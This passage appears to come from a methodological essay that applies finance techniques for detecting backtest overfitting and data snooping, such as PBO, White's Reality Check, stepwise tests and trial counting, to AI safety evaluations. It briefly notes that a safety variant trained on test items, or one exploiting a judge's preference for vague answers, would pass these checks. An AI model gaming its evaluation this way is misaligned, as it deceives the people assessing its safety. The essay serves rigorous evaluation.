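CSCV uses each split twice, swapping the choosing and testing halves the second time. If one variant wins every split, each of its scores on a choosing half therefore also appears as a score on a testing half. Its average drop between the two is then exactly zero, however much luck there is in its total. CSCV can detect luck that differs between the halves, but it can't distinguish a variant that was lucky throughout the test from a good one.

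### Low PBO with a bad winner, and high PBO with a good one

The PBO compares variants only with each other, so it can't show whether any of them beats the baseline. If the untrained model in the worked example passes 40 items in each family, Y is slightly better than no training. If every variant passed ten fewer items in every family, all three would be worse than the untrained model, but their rankings would stay the same and the PBO would still be one third.

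This happened in a trading search described in *What survives honest evaluation?*, in which a language model proposed 100 strategies. The PBO was 0.01, and the winner had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in the backtest. Over the next four years its ratio was 0.18, while holding all the shares earned 0.60. Most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner kept its rank even though its advantage had disappeared. In another search, with about 20 candidates, the PBO was 0.80 and the winner lost money afterwards, though according to the paper an estimate from so few candidates is coarse.

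Bailey and colleagues also suggest calculating the probability of loss, which is the share of splits in which the winner loses money on the other half. A safety team can instead count how often the winner scores below the baseline. In the original example, that happens in two of the six splits, when X and Z pass 70 items against the baseline's 80. With ten fewer passes per family, it happens in all six.

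PBO can also be high when the selected variant is good. If all the variants are excellent and about equally good, the one that wins on one half is not especially likely to rank well on the other. Bailey and colleagues list this among the method's limitations. A team in this position can't tell which variant is best, but it may not need to know, since any of them would be a good choice.

Even when the variants differ, the usual cut-off can be too strict, because CSCV evaluates a choice made with only half the data, which makes it harder to pick a good variant. Bailey and colleagues mention rejecting anything with a PBO above 5%. In the earlier version of the running example in which true pass rates vary with a standard deviation of 4 points and the errors are independent, the winner on 100 items falls below the median on the other 100 about 7% of the time, so the team would reject its search.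 But the team actually chooses using all 200 items, and a winner chosen that way would fall below the median on a fresh 200-item test only about 1% of the time.

A fairly low PBO doesn't mean a score is accurate. In the same example, the winner on 100 items loses about 7.5 points on average when the team scores it on the other 100, yet it usually stays in the top half. A team should therefore report the average drop along with the PBO. In the worked example with X, Y and Z, the average drop is 6.3 percentage points, all of it from the two splits in which the team chose X or Z.

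A flawed test can still produce a low PBO. *What survives honest evaluation?* reports that a strategy deliberately given access to the next day's returns passed both the deflated Sharpe ratio and PBO testing. A safety variant trained on the test items would also pass, because it would rank first on both halves. So would a variant that exploits a judge's preference for vague answers, if the preference applies to every scenario family. Bailey and colleagues warn that the PBO method can't correct a backtest built on wrong assumptions or account for market conditions that never occurred in the data. For a safety team, the equivalent of those missing market conditions is a kind of situation that none of its scenario families covers.

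### The scores of discarded variants

Calculating a PBO requires every candidate's results on the same set of observations, so a table of average scores is not enough. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a critical review of research on trading systems built from language models, points out that a PBO can't be calculated for the papers it covers because they report only averages. The same is true of safety papers that give one pass rate for each method. The research team can usually still calculate a PBO itself, provided it saved the item-by-item results of the variants it rejected.

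Bailey and colleagues warn that leaving out trials makes the PBO too low. Omissions can also make the PBO far too high, depending on which trials are missing. Suppose a team tries 150 equally good variants with independent errors but keeps only the ten highest scorers. These ten have nearly the same total score, so a high score on one half of the data usually means a low score on the other half. The PBO would average about 50% for the full set but above 90% for the top ten. Adding variants that were certain to fail makes the PBO too low, because any sensible variant then ranks above the median. A later section covers how to find unreported trials.

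The columns also have to match what the team could have chosen. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* gives an example with four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations, each run five times. A researcher who picks the configuration with the best average is choosing among 12 candidates, while one who picks the best single run is choosing among 60. The same applies to training seeds in safety work. A team that will deploy the best trained copy needs a column for each copy, while a team that will publish the method needs a column for each method, averaged over seeds.

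Finance researchers have already applied PBO to a problem close to model training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) treats each combination of training settings for a trading agent as one trial and estimates the probability of overfitting from the agents' validation returns.

### When every variant has already seen the whole test

CSCV treats the second half of each split as new data, but in a development loop it isn't new, because the team designed later variants using scores on all the items. This can mislead badly. In the earlier true-or-false example, a final answer sheet made by majority vote from the luckier of 1,500 random sheets scored about 94% on the test but only 50% on new questions.

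In a score matrix of all 1,501 sheets, the majority sheet gets about 94% right on any half of the questions, while the best random sheet gets about 67%. The majority sheet therefore ranks first on both halves of every split, so the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is zero even though that sheet contains no knowledge.

Bailey and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They say that for a guided search, in which earlier results determine what to try next, the matrix should contain only the final result of each search. A safety team that ran one loop of 150 variants would then have a single column and nothing to rank it against. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) notes that the method applies only when someone has to choose among several strategies.

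The team could run ten separate loops and compare their final variants. This would show how reliably the team can choose among the ten, but each loop would still have adapted to every family in the test. If all ten variants had adapted to the same quirks of the test, the PBO wouldn't reveal it.

To keep the second half unseen, the team would have to repeat the whole search for each split, showing the loop only the families in the first half. Four families would require six complete searches, and 16 blocks would require 12,870. Each search would also need a fresh start, but researchers would remember what worked in earlier ones. AI agents without access to the earlier logs could come closer to a fresh start than people can.

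*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) shows that adaptive searches produce statistically significant backtests even when returns are unpredictable. To audit for this, Nikolopoulos runs the entire research process on artificial markets with unpredictable returns. The process fails the audit if it reports a significant result there. A safety team could run a similar test by secretly putting variants that have no effect into its loop, so that their scores differ only by chance, and measuring how large an improvement the loop reports.

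PBO also stops being useful once a team starts optimising it. Bailey and colleagues call using CSCV to guide the search "a gross misuse of our method". A team that kept changing its list of variants or its blocks until the PBO looked acceptable would again be selecting for luck, this time in the PBO estimate.

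## Testing the best variant by resampling all of them together

A Bonferroni-type correction doesn't account for how strongly the variants' errors are correlated, so it allows for the worst case. A team that has saved its item-by-item results can do better by drawing new samples of items from its own test, recalculating every variant's score on each sample, and seeing how large a lead the best variant could get by luck alone.

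White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, introduced this test for forecasting models and trading strategies. Data snooping means using one set of data more than once, for example to choose a model and then to judge it. The null hypothesis is that no candidate beats the baseline:

max E(*d*ₖ) ≤ 0

Here *d*ₖ is candidate *k*'s advantage over the baseline on one observation, E(*d*ₖ) is the true average of that advantage, and max denotes the largest of these averages. The test statistic is the largest average advantage in the actual data. Its distribution under the null hypothesis has no convenient formula when the candidates are correlated, so White estimates it with a bootstrap. This method builds new samples by drawing from the existing observations with replacement.

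### The steps for a safety evaluation

1. Score the baseline and all the variants on the same items. Make a table with one row for each item and one column for each variant. Enter 1 if only the variant passes, −1 if only the baseline passes, and 0 otherwise.
2. Average each column. The highest average is the winner's lead.
3. Recentre the table by subtracting each column's average from every entry in that column.
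4. Draw scenario families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Copy all the rows of each drawn family into a new table, with every column included.
5. Average each column of the new table and record the highest average.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 at least 1,000 times, the minimum that Romano and Wolf (2005), in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping*, recommend for a related test. The p-value is the share of recorded values that are at least as high as the winner's lead.

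Recentring simulates a test in which every variant is exactly as good as the baseline. Without it, the winner's resampled average would vary around its observed lead, so about half of the resamples would match or beat that lead however strong the evidence was.

Drawing whole families keeps related items together, as in the PBO calculation. White likewise draws blocks of consecutive days.

The earlier example with variants X, Y and Z is small enough to work out exactly. The baseline passes 40 of the 50 items in each of the four families, and Y has the best total, with a lead of 2 percentage points. After recentring, X is 10 points above the baseline on families A and B and 10 below it on C and D. Z is 9 points below on A and B and 9 above on C and D. Y is level everywhere. The result of each resample depends only on how many of its four draws are A or B:

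| Draws that are A or B | Share of resamples | X | Y | Z | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | −10 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 4/16 | −5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 10 | 0 | −9 | 10 |

The highest average is at least 2 points in 10 of the 16 cases, so the p-value is about 0.63. With these three variants, a lead of 2 points is no evidence of a real improvement.

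### How the test deals with correlated variants

Each row the team draws contains every variant's result on one item. If 30 variants pass and fail nearly the same items, their averages rise and fall together across resamples, and the group is only slightly more likely to produce a lucky lead than a single variant. Because drawing whole rows preserves this overlap, the team doesn't have to estimate a correlation or an effective number of independent trials.

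Romano and Wolf illustrate this with candidates that are perfectly correlated. All their p-values are then the same, so no correction is necessary, but Bonferroni would still multiply by the number of candidates. For the 88% winner among 150 variants in the running example, the p-value falls steadily as the correlation rises. These figures assume that each variant's lead has a standard error of 2.83 points:

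| Correlation between the variants' leads | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.002 |

The leads are almost certain to be somewhat correlated, because the team subtracts the same baseline answers from every variant's answers. Any luck in the baseline shifts all 150 leads together. If the baseline is as similar to each variant as the variants are to each other, any two leads will have a correlation of 0.5.

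White tried the test on 3,654 models for predicting the next day's return on the S&P 500 share index. Each model used three of 29 indicators that traders calculate from past prices, and the baseline used none of them. Over 758 days, the best model predicted the market's direction correctly 54.7% of the time, compared with 50.8% for the baseline. Its p-value was 0.0036 when it was tested as if it were the only model, and 0.204 under the Reality Check.

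A Bonferroni correction would have given the maximum p-value of 1. By my calculation, about 63 independent attempts would raise the p-value from 0.0036 to 0.204, so the 3,654 models were far from independent. White also tracked the p-value as he added models one at a time. It fell whenever a new model took the lead and otherwise rose slowly, with modest flat stretches because the models' forecasts were fairly similar.

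### Bad variants and noisy variants

The Reality Check can miss a good variant when very bad ones are added to the test. Recentring treats a variant that is 30 points worse than the baseline as if it were as good as the baseline, so its noise can raise the threshold that the best variant must pass.

In 2005 the economist Peter Hansen published a test for superior predictive ability that makes two changes. It divides each candidate's lead by its standard error (studentizing), and it stops very poor candidates from influencing the distribution of the maximum.

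Suppose 140 of the 150 variants in the running example broke during training and pass only 50% of items, while one of the other ten scores 88%. If the errors are independent and the team knows the baseline exactly, the Reality Check gives a p-value of about 0.8, partly because scores near 50% are noisier than scores near 80%. Studentizing lowers the p-value to about 0.3, and leaving out the broken variants lowers it to about 0.02.

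*AFE Week 4 handout* describes studentizing as very important in practice. It adds that a researcher can ignore the other change if none of the models is very poor, though this may be hard to ensure when a program generates the models. The same difficulty arises when AI agents propose safety methods.

### Naming every variant that beats the baseline

Both tests answer only whether the best variant beats the baseline. A team choosing a shortlist wants to know which others do too. Romano and Wolf answer this with a stepwise procedure:

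1. Find the lead that the best variant would exceed by luck in only 5% of resamples.
2. Declare every variant with a larger lead to be better than the baseline.
3. Remove those variants and recalculate the threshold from the ones that remain.
4. Repeat until no further variant passes.

The threshold usually falls at each step because fewer variants remain that could produce a high maximum by luck. The stepwise method improves on the Reality Check in the same way that Holm's method improves on Bonferroni's.

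The extra steps help most when many variants work. In the running example with independent errors, a variant needs 89.6% to pass the first step. If three variants pass, the threshold for the other 147 hardly changes, but if 100 pass, it falls to 88.7% for the remaining 50.

White had shown that his test limits false discoveries when no candidate beats the baseline. Romano and Wolf proved that their stepwise procedure limits the chance of any false discovery no matter which candidates are really better, at least in large samples. Safety teams need this stronger guarantee because some of their variants probably do work.

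A team may not have to write its own code for these tests. The *References* page in the documentation for arch, a statistical software library, lists all three papers among the sources for one of the library's modules.

### What the team has to store

The Reality Check requires little storage. White notes that a researcher can continue a search by keeping the best lead over the baseline so far, the highest recentred average in each resample, and the random seed that reproduces the draws. With 1,000 resamples, that is about 1,000 numbers, however many variants the researcher has tried. The researcher also needs the baseline's results and the test items to score the next variant.

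White suggests that researchers in different places could use this to extend one another's searches without sharing their models. The organisers of a safety benchmark could similarly update the stored maxima after every submission, while each team kept its rejected methods private. This would work only if teams submitted every variant they tried.

Within one team, it is better to keep the full table. For 150 variants and 200 items, the table has only 30,000 entries, and the team needs them to recalculate the maximum after the stepwise procedure removes variants. The team should also record each item's scenario family and keep the results of failed runs.

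### Estimating what a search will deliver

A small p-value suggests that the winner beats the baseline but doesn't show by how much. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) aim to estimate the performance of the whole tune-then-deploy procedure, meaning how well the deployed system will do on new items if a team searches with a fixed budget and deploys whatever the search returns. One winner's score doesn't measure this, because another search could return a different winner.

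Their method, SIREN, starts after the search has finished. The team freezes a shortlist of candidates and scores them on a separate pool of items that the search never used. SIREN then splits this pool in half at random. It gives more weight to candidates that score higher on one half, then uses those weights to average the candidates' scores on the other half. It repeats this for several random splits, ten in the main experiments, and averages the results.

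An item can affect the final estimate by changing the candidates' weights if it falls in the half that sets them, or their scores if it falls in the other half. SIREN calculates each item's combined effect across all the splits, multiplies it by a random number from a normal distribution, and adds up the results for all the items. Repeating this 2,000 times with new random numbers shows how much the estimate would vary with a different pool of items. This method, called a multiplier bootstrap, is fast because it doesn't repeat the search or the splits.

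In simulations with 100 to 2,000 items and two to ten candidates, SIREN's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 93.9% to 95.9% of the time. With ten candidates, the average interval was about 9 points wide on 200 items and 2.7 points wide on 2,000.

The gradual weights matter when candidates are nearly tied. If the rule picks the top scorer, a single item can change the choice, and the bootstrap works poorly with such jumps. In simulations of near-ties, intervals for that rule contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with at least 93.7% for gradual weights.

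Zhang and colleagues also tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. They used eleven open models, four search budgets and two ways of searching for better prompts, which were random search and a program called DSPy. They compared SIREN's estimate and the shortlist's best score with a reference value for SIREN's own weighted rule. The average differences, in percentage points, were:

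| Subject and search method | Best score | SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

These figures make the best score look more inflated than it was. The reference value is the expected performance of a candidate chosen at random according to the weights, which were nearly equal in these experiments. A candidate with 40% accuracy was only about 11% more likely to be chosen than one with 30%. A team that deploys the top scorer should usually do better than the reference value.

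When Zhang and colleagues instead judged each method by how its own rule performed on fresh data, the difference disappeared. The average error was 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN, and in 165 of 176 cases both correctly indicated whether tuning had helped. The best score was probably accurate because each shortlist had only six or ten candidates, and the team scored them on more than 1,000 items that the search had never used.

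SIREN also covers only part of the procedure it is meant to evaluate. Its guarantees are conditional on the finished search and the shortlist, so its intervals don't include the variation from running the search again. A safety team could use it to compare the shortlists from two search budgets. If the team has already chosen the variant it will deploy, scoring that variant on unused items is a simpler and more direct way to measure its performance.

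### Where resampling items goes wrong

A bootstrap can reproduce only the variation in the test. In the X, Y and Z example, Y beats the baseline by one item in every family, so its recentred average is zero in every resample. If Y were the only variant, its p-value would be zero, which is absurd for a lead of four items out of 200. Studentizing would make this worse, because Y's estimated standard error is also zero.

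Even in less extreme cases, four families are too few. They allow only 35 different resamples (three benchmarks allow only ten), and the bootstrap's standard error is typically about 13% too small. Resampling individual items instead would only hide the problem, because it treats related items as independent. A test with 40 families of five items would support the method much better than one with four families of 50, though both have 200 items.

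Resampling items also can't show how much a method's results depend on the training seed. Each column in the table comes from one trained model, and the bootstrap shows how that model's score would vary on other items. Suppose a team uses a useless method to train 150 models with different seeds, and some of them really are safer than the baseline. With enough items, the Reality Check will correctly show that the best model is safer, but the team would be wrong to conclude that the method works. To test the method, the team needs several seeds for each variant and for the baseline, and must resample the seeds as well as the families. With only two or three seeds each, it again has too little variation to resample.

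The Reality Check fails most seriously when a team designs variants after seeing scores on the same items. In the earlier true-or-false example, a majority vote of the luckier random answer sheets scored 69% on 200 questions, although it contained no knowledge. The Reality Check would give that sheet a p-value of almost zero against a 50% baseline, even if the table included all 150 random sheets. This is because the bootstrap varies the questions but keeps the answer sheets fixed, when different questions would have produced a different majority vote.

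To include this effect, the team would have to repeat the whole search for each resample. With 1,000 resamples and 150 variants, it would have to train 150,000 models. Zhang and colleagues leave open-ended adaptive search to future work, and SIREN avoids the problem by requiring a separate pool of items. A safety team can do the same with the Reality Check by freezing a shortlist and testing it on items that the search did not use.

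## Counting attempts, including the unreported ones

Most of the corrections so far need the number of variants the team tried, and PBO and the Reality Check also need every variant's results. Readers of a safety paper rarely have either, and the team often doesn't know the full number. Finance has the same problem. Harvey and Liu concede that nobody observes the entire history of tests, so the number used in their haircut is a judgement. López de Prado, quoted in Benefits Canada, says journals don't know how many experiments a researcher ran before submitting a paper.

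### What a team leaves out of its count

Many trials never enter the count because nobody thinks of them as attempts. Suppose the team in the running example logs 150 variants. It may also have done some of the following:

- stopped training runs early because their first scores looked poor
- reworded the judge's instructions and scored everything again
- tried several prompts for the same trained model
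- saved each model at several points in training (checkpoints) and reported the best one
- dropped a benchmark on which the method did badly

Each of these adds another chance of a lucky score if the team sees a score before it decides. An abandoned run counts as an attempt because the team would have kept it if the early score had been good. Correcting a faulty judge is good practice, but people look harder for faults when a score disappoints them. If the team scores 150 variants at three checkpoints with two versions of the judge, it has 900 scores to choose from.

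No team can count the variants that other teams try on the same public test. Suppose 100 teams each try ten useless variants, and only the team with the highest score publishes. That team can honestly report ten variants, which would suggest an inflation of about 4.5 points. But its score is the best of 1,000 scores, so the expected inflation is about 9.2 points if the errors are independent.

### How evaluation choices move a safety score

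*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much a safety score depends on how researchers run the test. The main study scored 60,112 responses from six models on four benchmarks. It compared direct questions with three kinds of scaffold, software that guides a model through several steps or divides a task among several copies of it.

The form of the question turned out to matter more than most of the scaffolds. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models matched multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions:

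| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The question format even changed which model came first on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% on open-ended questions. Some of these differences may come from the scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones.

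The scoring rule can also change a finding. Gringras compared a language-model judge with a simple rule that searches for refusal keywords. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. On one measure of DeepSeek V3.2's behaviour, the keyword rule showed a fall of 14.2 points, while the judge showed a rise of 3.6.

A larger trial count can't correct for this, because the rise isn't luck. Switching from multiple choice to open-ended questions would raise the sycophancy score on fresh items too. A team that changed the format between testing its baseline and testing its variant could report a gain of almost 20 points without training anything. The team has to score the baseline and the variant in the same way, and if it tries both formats before choosing which comparison to publish, that choice is one more selection.

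The statistical analysis offers further choices. Gringras's plan listed 29, and even two options for each would allow more than 500 million analyses. Gringras ran a main set of 18 analyses. In all 18, safety was significantly lower with a "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question into parts and has separate copies of the model answer them, and the drop in the primary analysis was 7.3 points. A simpler scaffold called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, lowered safety by 0.8 points, and that drop was significant in only 12 of the 18. A researcher who ran only one analysis could therefore have reported that ReAct significantly lowered safety, or that it had no significant effect.

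### How much an error in the count matters

For estimating inflation, the order of magnitude of the trial count matters much more than the exact number. In the running example with independent errors, the expected inflation is about 4.5 points for 10 trials, 7.6 for 150 and 10.9 for 10,000. If the team logged 150 trials but ran 300, its estimate of inflation is too low by only about 0.6 points.

The exact count matters more when a result is close to the cut-off for significance:

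| Winning score | Adjusted p-value, 10 trials | 150 trials | 10,000 trials | Most trials at which it is still significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.02 | 0.30 | above 0.99 | 21 |
| 90% | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.87 | about 250 |
| 92% | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.10 | about 4,600 |
| 94% | 0.000004 | 0.00006 | 0.004 | about 140,000 |

A winning result of 90% is significant after 150 trials but not after 300, when its adjusted p-value is 0.06. A winning result of 94% would remain significant for almost any plausible number of trials.

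The last column is useful when nobody knows how many trials were actually run. A team can report how many independent trials it would take to make its result insignificant, and readers can decide whether the real search was larger than that. Few readers would believe that a team made more than 140,000 attempts to find a 94% winner, but most would easily believe it made 22 to find an 88% winner.

### The effective number of trials

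The effective number of trials is the number of independent trials that would produce the same selection effect as the correlated trials the team ran.

López de Prado and Lewis (2019) developed an algorithm that estimates this number by sorting trials into clusters. The aim is a high correlation within each cluster and a low correlation between clusters. A safety team could apply the idea as follows:

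1. Make a table of every variant's result on every item. From each result, subtract the average of all the variants on that item, so that easy and hard items don't make every variant look alike.
2. Calculate the correlation ρ between each pair of variants and convert it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for identical results and 1 for exactly opposite ones.
3. Sort the variants into two clusters so that those in the same cluster are close together. Do the same with three clusters, four and so on.
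4. Judge each arrangement by how much closer the variants are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. Keep the best arrangement.
5. Run the procedure again on the weaker clusters. CAIA, a professional association for investment analysts, explains that people can check this step by comparing the average quality of those clusters before and after.
6. Use the final number of clusters as the effective number of trials.

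Suppose the 150 variants form 15 clusters of ten, and errors in different clusters are independent. If the ten variants in a cluster always make the same errors, the effective number of attempts is 15 and the expected inflation is about 5.0 points. If their errors differ somewhat, the team also benefits from luck when it picks the best of each ten, so the effective number is higher than 15 and the expected inflation is between 5.0 and 7.6 points.

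*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* mentions two alternatives. It recommends the first, hierarchical clustering, for a "conservative lower bound" on the number of trials. But a low number of trials gives a lenient correction, so a team that wants to avoid false claims shouldn't treat a lower bound as the cautious choice. The second method uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the variation the trials share.

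The right effective number of trials also depends on whether it is used to estimate inflation or to adjust a p-value. If the 150 variants' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation of 5.3 points calculated earlier is what roughly 20 independent trials would produce, but the adjusted p-value of 0.11 for a winner scoring 88% corresponds to about 50 independent trials.

A team should also avoid correcting for the same correlation twice. In this example, it can keep all 150 trials and count only the noise that differs between variants, which lowers the standard error from 2.83 points to 2.0, or it can keep the standard error of 2.83 and use 20 effective trials. Either correction gives an inflation of about 5.3 points. Applying both, with 20 trials and a standard error of 2.0, gives only 3.8.

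None of these methods can account for trials that are missing from the table.

### Estimating unpublished attempts from published ones

In *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014) tried to estimate how many attempts finance researchers had never published. They collected 316 factors from 313 papers. A factor is a variable that supposedly explains why some shares earn more than others, such as company size. Nearly all the published factors had a *t* above 1.96, the usual cut-off for significance, because researchers rarely publish those that fail.

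The published values still contain information about the missing ones. A useless factor that passes 1.96 usually only just passes it, and only about 3% of such factors would exceed 3.16. In the sample that Harvey and colleagues analysed, half did, so luck alone is a poor explanation for the whole set. They used the shape of this distribution to fit a model:

1. Each factor that researchers try has some chance of being useless. The true returns of the others follow a distribution in which high returns are rarer than low ones.
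2. Every factor has 20 years of monthly returns, and every pair of factors has the same correlation.
3. Researchers publish nothing below a *t* of 1.96, only half of the results between 1.96 and 2.57, and everything above that.
4. A computer simulates this process many times. It searches for the number of factors tried, the share that are useless and the average return of the rest that best reproduce the published results.

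Harvey and colleagues couldn't estimate the correlation reliably, so they tried several values. They also tested a harsher assumption, in which researchers publish only a third of the results between 1.96 and 2.57:

| Assumed correlation | Factors tried, half published | Share that are real | Factors tried, a third published | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,297 | 60% | 2,458 | 32% |
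| 0.2 | 1,378 | 56% | 2,696 | 28% |
| 0.8 | 3,110 | 16% | 5,392 | 8% |

A correlation of 0.2 fitted best under the first assumption, though Harvey and colleagues regard this as only suggestive. The estimated number of attempts varies more than fourfold across the table, and the share of real factors varies even more. But the *t*-statistic a new factor needs to keep the family-wise error rate at 5% stays between about 3.4 and 4.2. This is partly because a high correlation raises the estimated number of attempts but reduces how much each one adds to the selection effect.

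Safety research doesn't yet have the data for a model like this. In one respect the task would be easier, because readers can calculate an approximate *t* from two pass rates and the number of items. But safety papers use different models, attacks and judges, so their results are hard to pool. They also have no common cut-off like 1.96, which makes it hard to model which results go unpublished. Some teams may also withhold results that could help attackers, regardless of statistical significance.

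The logs of automated searches would be a good place to start. The 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues analysed could help estimate how often an agent's idea works and how large the real effects tend to be, but not how many failed attempts human researchers leave out of their papers.

### Reporting every trial

The simplest solution is for researchers to publish the results they discarded. López de Prado argues for this in *A Data Science Solution to the Multiple-Testing Crisis in Financial Research* (2019), where he gives a real example of such a disclosure and uses it to calculate an investment strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio. Harvey and his co-authors (2018) offer a broader research protocol for quantitative finance, including machine learning. But most finance journals don't require authors to declare how many computer trials they ran, while medical journals and regulators increasingly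 require the results of all trials.

Reporting in alignment research also seems to be patchy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked ten alignment papers in a pilot study. Nine discussed their limitations, but only one met the standard for complete reporting, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. These figures are very rough because one person judged only ten papers. The 95% interval for the share of papers with complete reporting is 2% to 40%.

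A useful record for a safety paper would have one entry for every trial, including the failed and abandoned ones. Each entry would contain:

- the result on every item
- the exact versions of the model, judge and prompts
- the earlier trials whose scores the team had seen
- the reason for keeping or dropping the variant

AI agents can log most of this automatically, but people have to add the decisions they make outside the search, such as restarting it with new instructions or replacing a benchmark after a pilot run.

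Automatic logs can also be wrong or incomplete. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses on the sycophancy test because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them instead of Gemini 3 Pro, the model under study. The log of the judge's verdicts also lacked request identifiers, so 905 entries could each have come from more than one request.

In preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses, tests and planned analysis before they collect the data, so readers can spot later changes that might otherwise stay hidden. Gringras describes this practice as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The scaffold study had a registered plan, and the paper lists nine departures from it, four of which have since been corrected. An earlier version used the keyword rule for refusals, although the plan specified a language-model judge. When Gringras went back to the judge, two findings reversed.

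The plan didn't prevent every mistake. Gringras had registered a set of questions as a test of sycophancy, then realised that they tested factual knowledge about AI, and added a proper sycophancy test in an addendum. Gringras also predicted in the plan that scaffolds wouldn't affect TruthfulQA scores, but map-reduce lowered them by 19.3 points, and Gringras reported that the prediction had failed.

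A team can't register 150 variants in advance if each one depends on earlier scores. It can still register the baseline, the judge, the rule for choosing a checkpoint, the treatment of failed runs and a maximum number of trials. It can also commit to one final test of the winning variant.

The main obstacle to disclosing every trial is that it makes a result look weaker. Suppose two teams each run 150 trials, and each team's best result is 88%. The team that reports all 150 gets an adjusted p-value of 0.30, while the team that reports only ten gets 0.02. Full disclosure also lets competitors see which ideas failed, and it may reveal working attacks. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure to allow for commercial secrets and dangerous information. Even a team that has to keep its methods secret could usually publish the number of trials and their scores.

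When a paper doesn't report the number of attempts, reviewers could assume a large one, such as 1,000, to weaken the incentive to leave it out. A team could still report a false number. Benchmark organisers could check it if all scoring had to go through their own server, but they still wouldn't know what the team had tried on other tests.

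## How selected trading strategies performed afterwards

Finance researchers can measure how misleading selected backtests were by tracking the strategies after someone chose them. On average, the strategies lose between a quarter and nearly all of their backtested return, depending on who chose them and how much data the choosers had.

### Strategies sold by banks or written by amateurs

Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2016), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, studied 215 rule-based strategies that investment banks had promoted to clients. They started from a database of about 3,000 and kept the ones with enough data, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). The median strategy lost 73% of its Sharpe ratio when it went live. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* gives the median ratios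 as 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. The percentage drop in Sharpe ratio was over 30 points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. Overfitting would produce this pattern, because a complex rule has more settings to tune.

A follow-up study, LeCompte's *Alternative Beta Live*, reports a live Sharpe ratio of 0.88 for 349 bank strategies between 2008 and 2017, but this isn't comparable with the median of 0.31. The average excess return was only 0.80% a year, which implies a volatility of about 0.9%. That is very low for a single strategy, so the ratio probably describes a portfolio of all 349, in which many of the ups and downs cancel out.

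*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) examined 888 algorithms from Quantopian, a platform where anyone could write and backtest a trading strategy. It compared each algorithm's backtest with at least six months of later data. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more backtests a user had run, the further the algorithm fell short of its backtest afterwards. The 2.5% figure partly reflects the short follow-up. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of data has a standard error of about 1.4, so even a perfect forecast of each algorithm's true Sharpe ratio would have left much of the variation unexplained.

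Some of the decline has causes other than tuning. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) examined 1,726 strategies that ten institutions had launched, with all returns scaled to the same volatility. The average return was 4.1% a year in the twelve months before launch and 1.0% in the twelve months after. Liu then compared each strategy with the average of the others of its type, such as momentum strategies. On that measure, backtest results were almost useless for predicting live performance. The strategies had looked good mainly because their whole type was doing well at the time, and those launched after the strongest runs declined the most.

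A correction for the number of trials wouldn't account for this, because the good conditions raised every strategy of that type. Liu also considers the measured decline a lower bound, since the data exclude trading costs and strategies that the institutions never launched. Liu works for the asset manager that supplied the data.

### Predictors published in journals

Academic results have held up better. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) rebuilt 97 predictors (much the same as the factors described earlier) from 80 studies. For most predictors, they simulated buying the fifth of shares it ranked highest and betting against the fifth it ranked lowest.

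They compared three periods: the original sample (27 years on average), the gap between its end and publication (under five years), and the time after publication (13 years). Returns averaged 0.58% a month in the original sample, and were 26% lower in the gap and 58% lower after publication. Those two declines come from a regression that allows each predictor its own average. Comparing the simple averages for the three periods gives declines of 31% and 55%.

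The gap between the end of a study's sample and its publication helps separate statistical bias from the effect of traders acting on the research. Any luck in the original result should disappear as soon as the sample ends, but most traders learn about a predictor only when a journal publishes it. Some will have read early drafts, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall in returns before publication as an upper bound on statistical bias. They attribute the further 32-point fall after publication to trading by people who had read the research.

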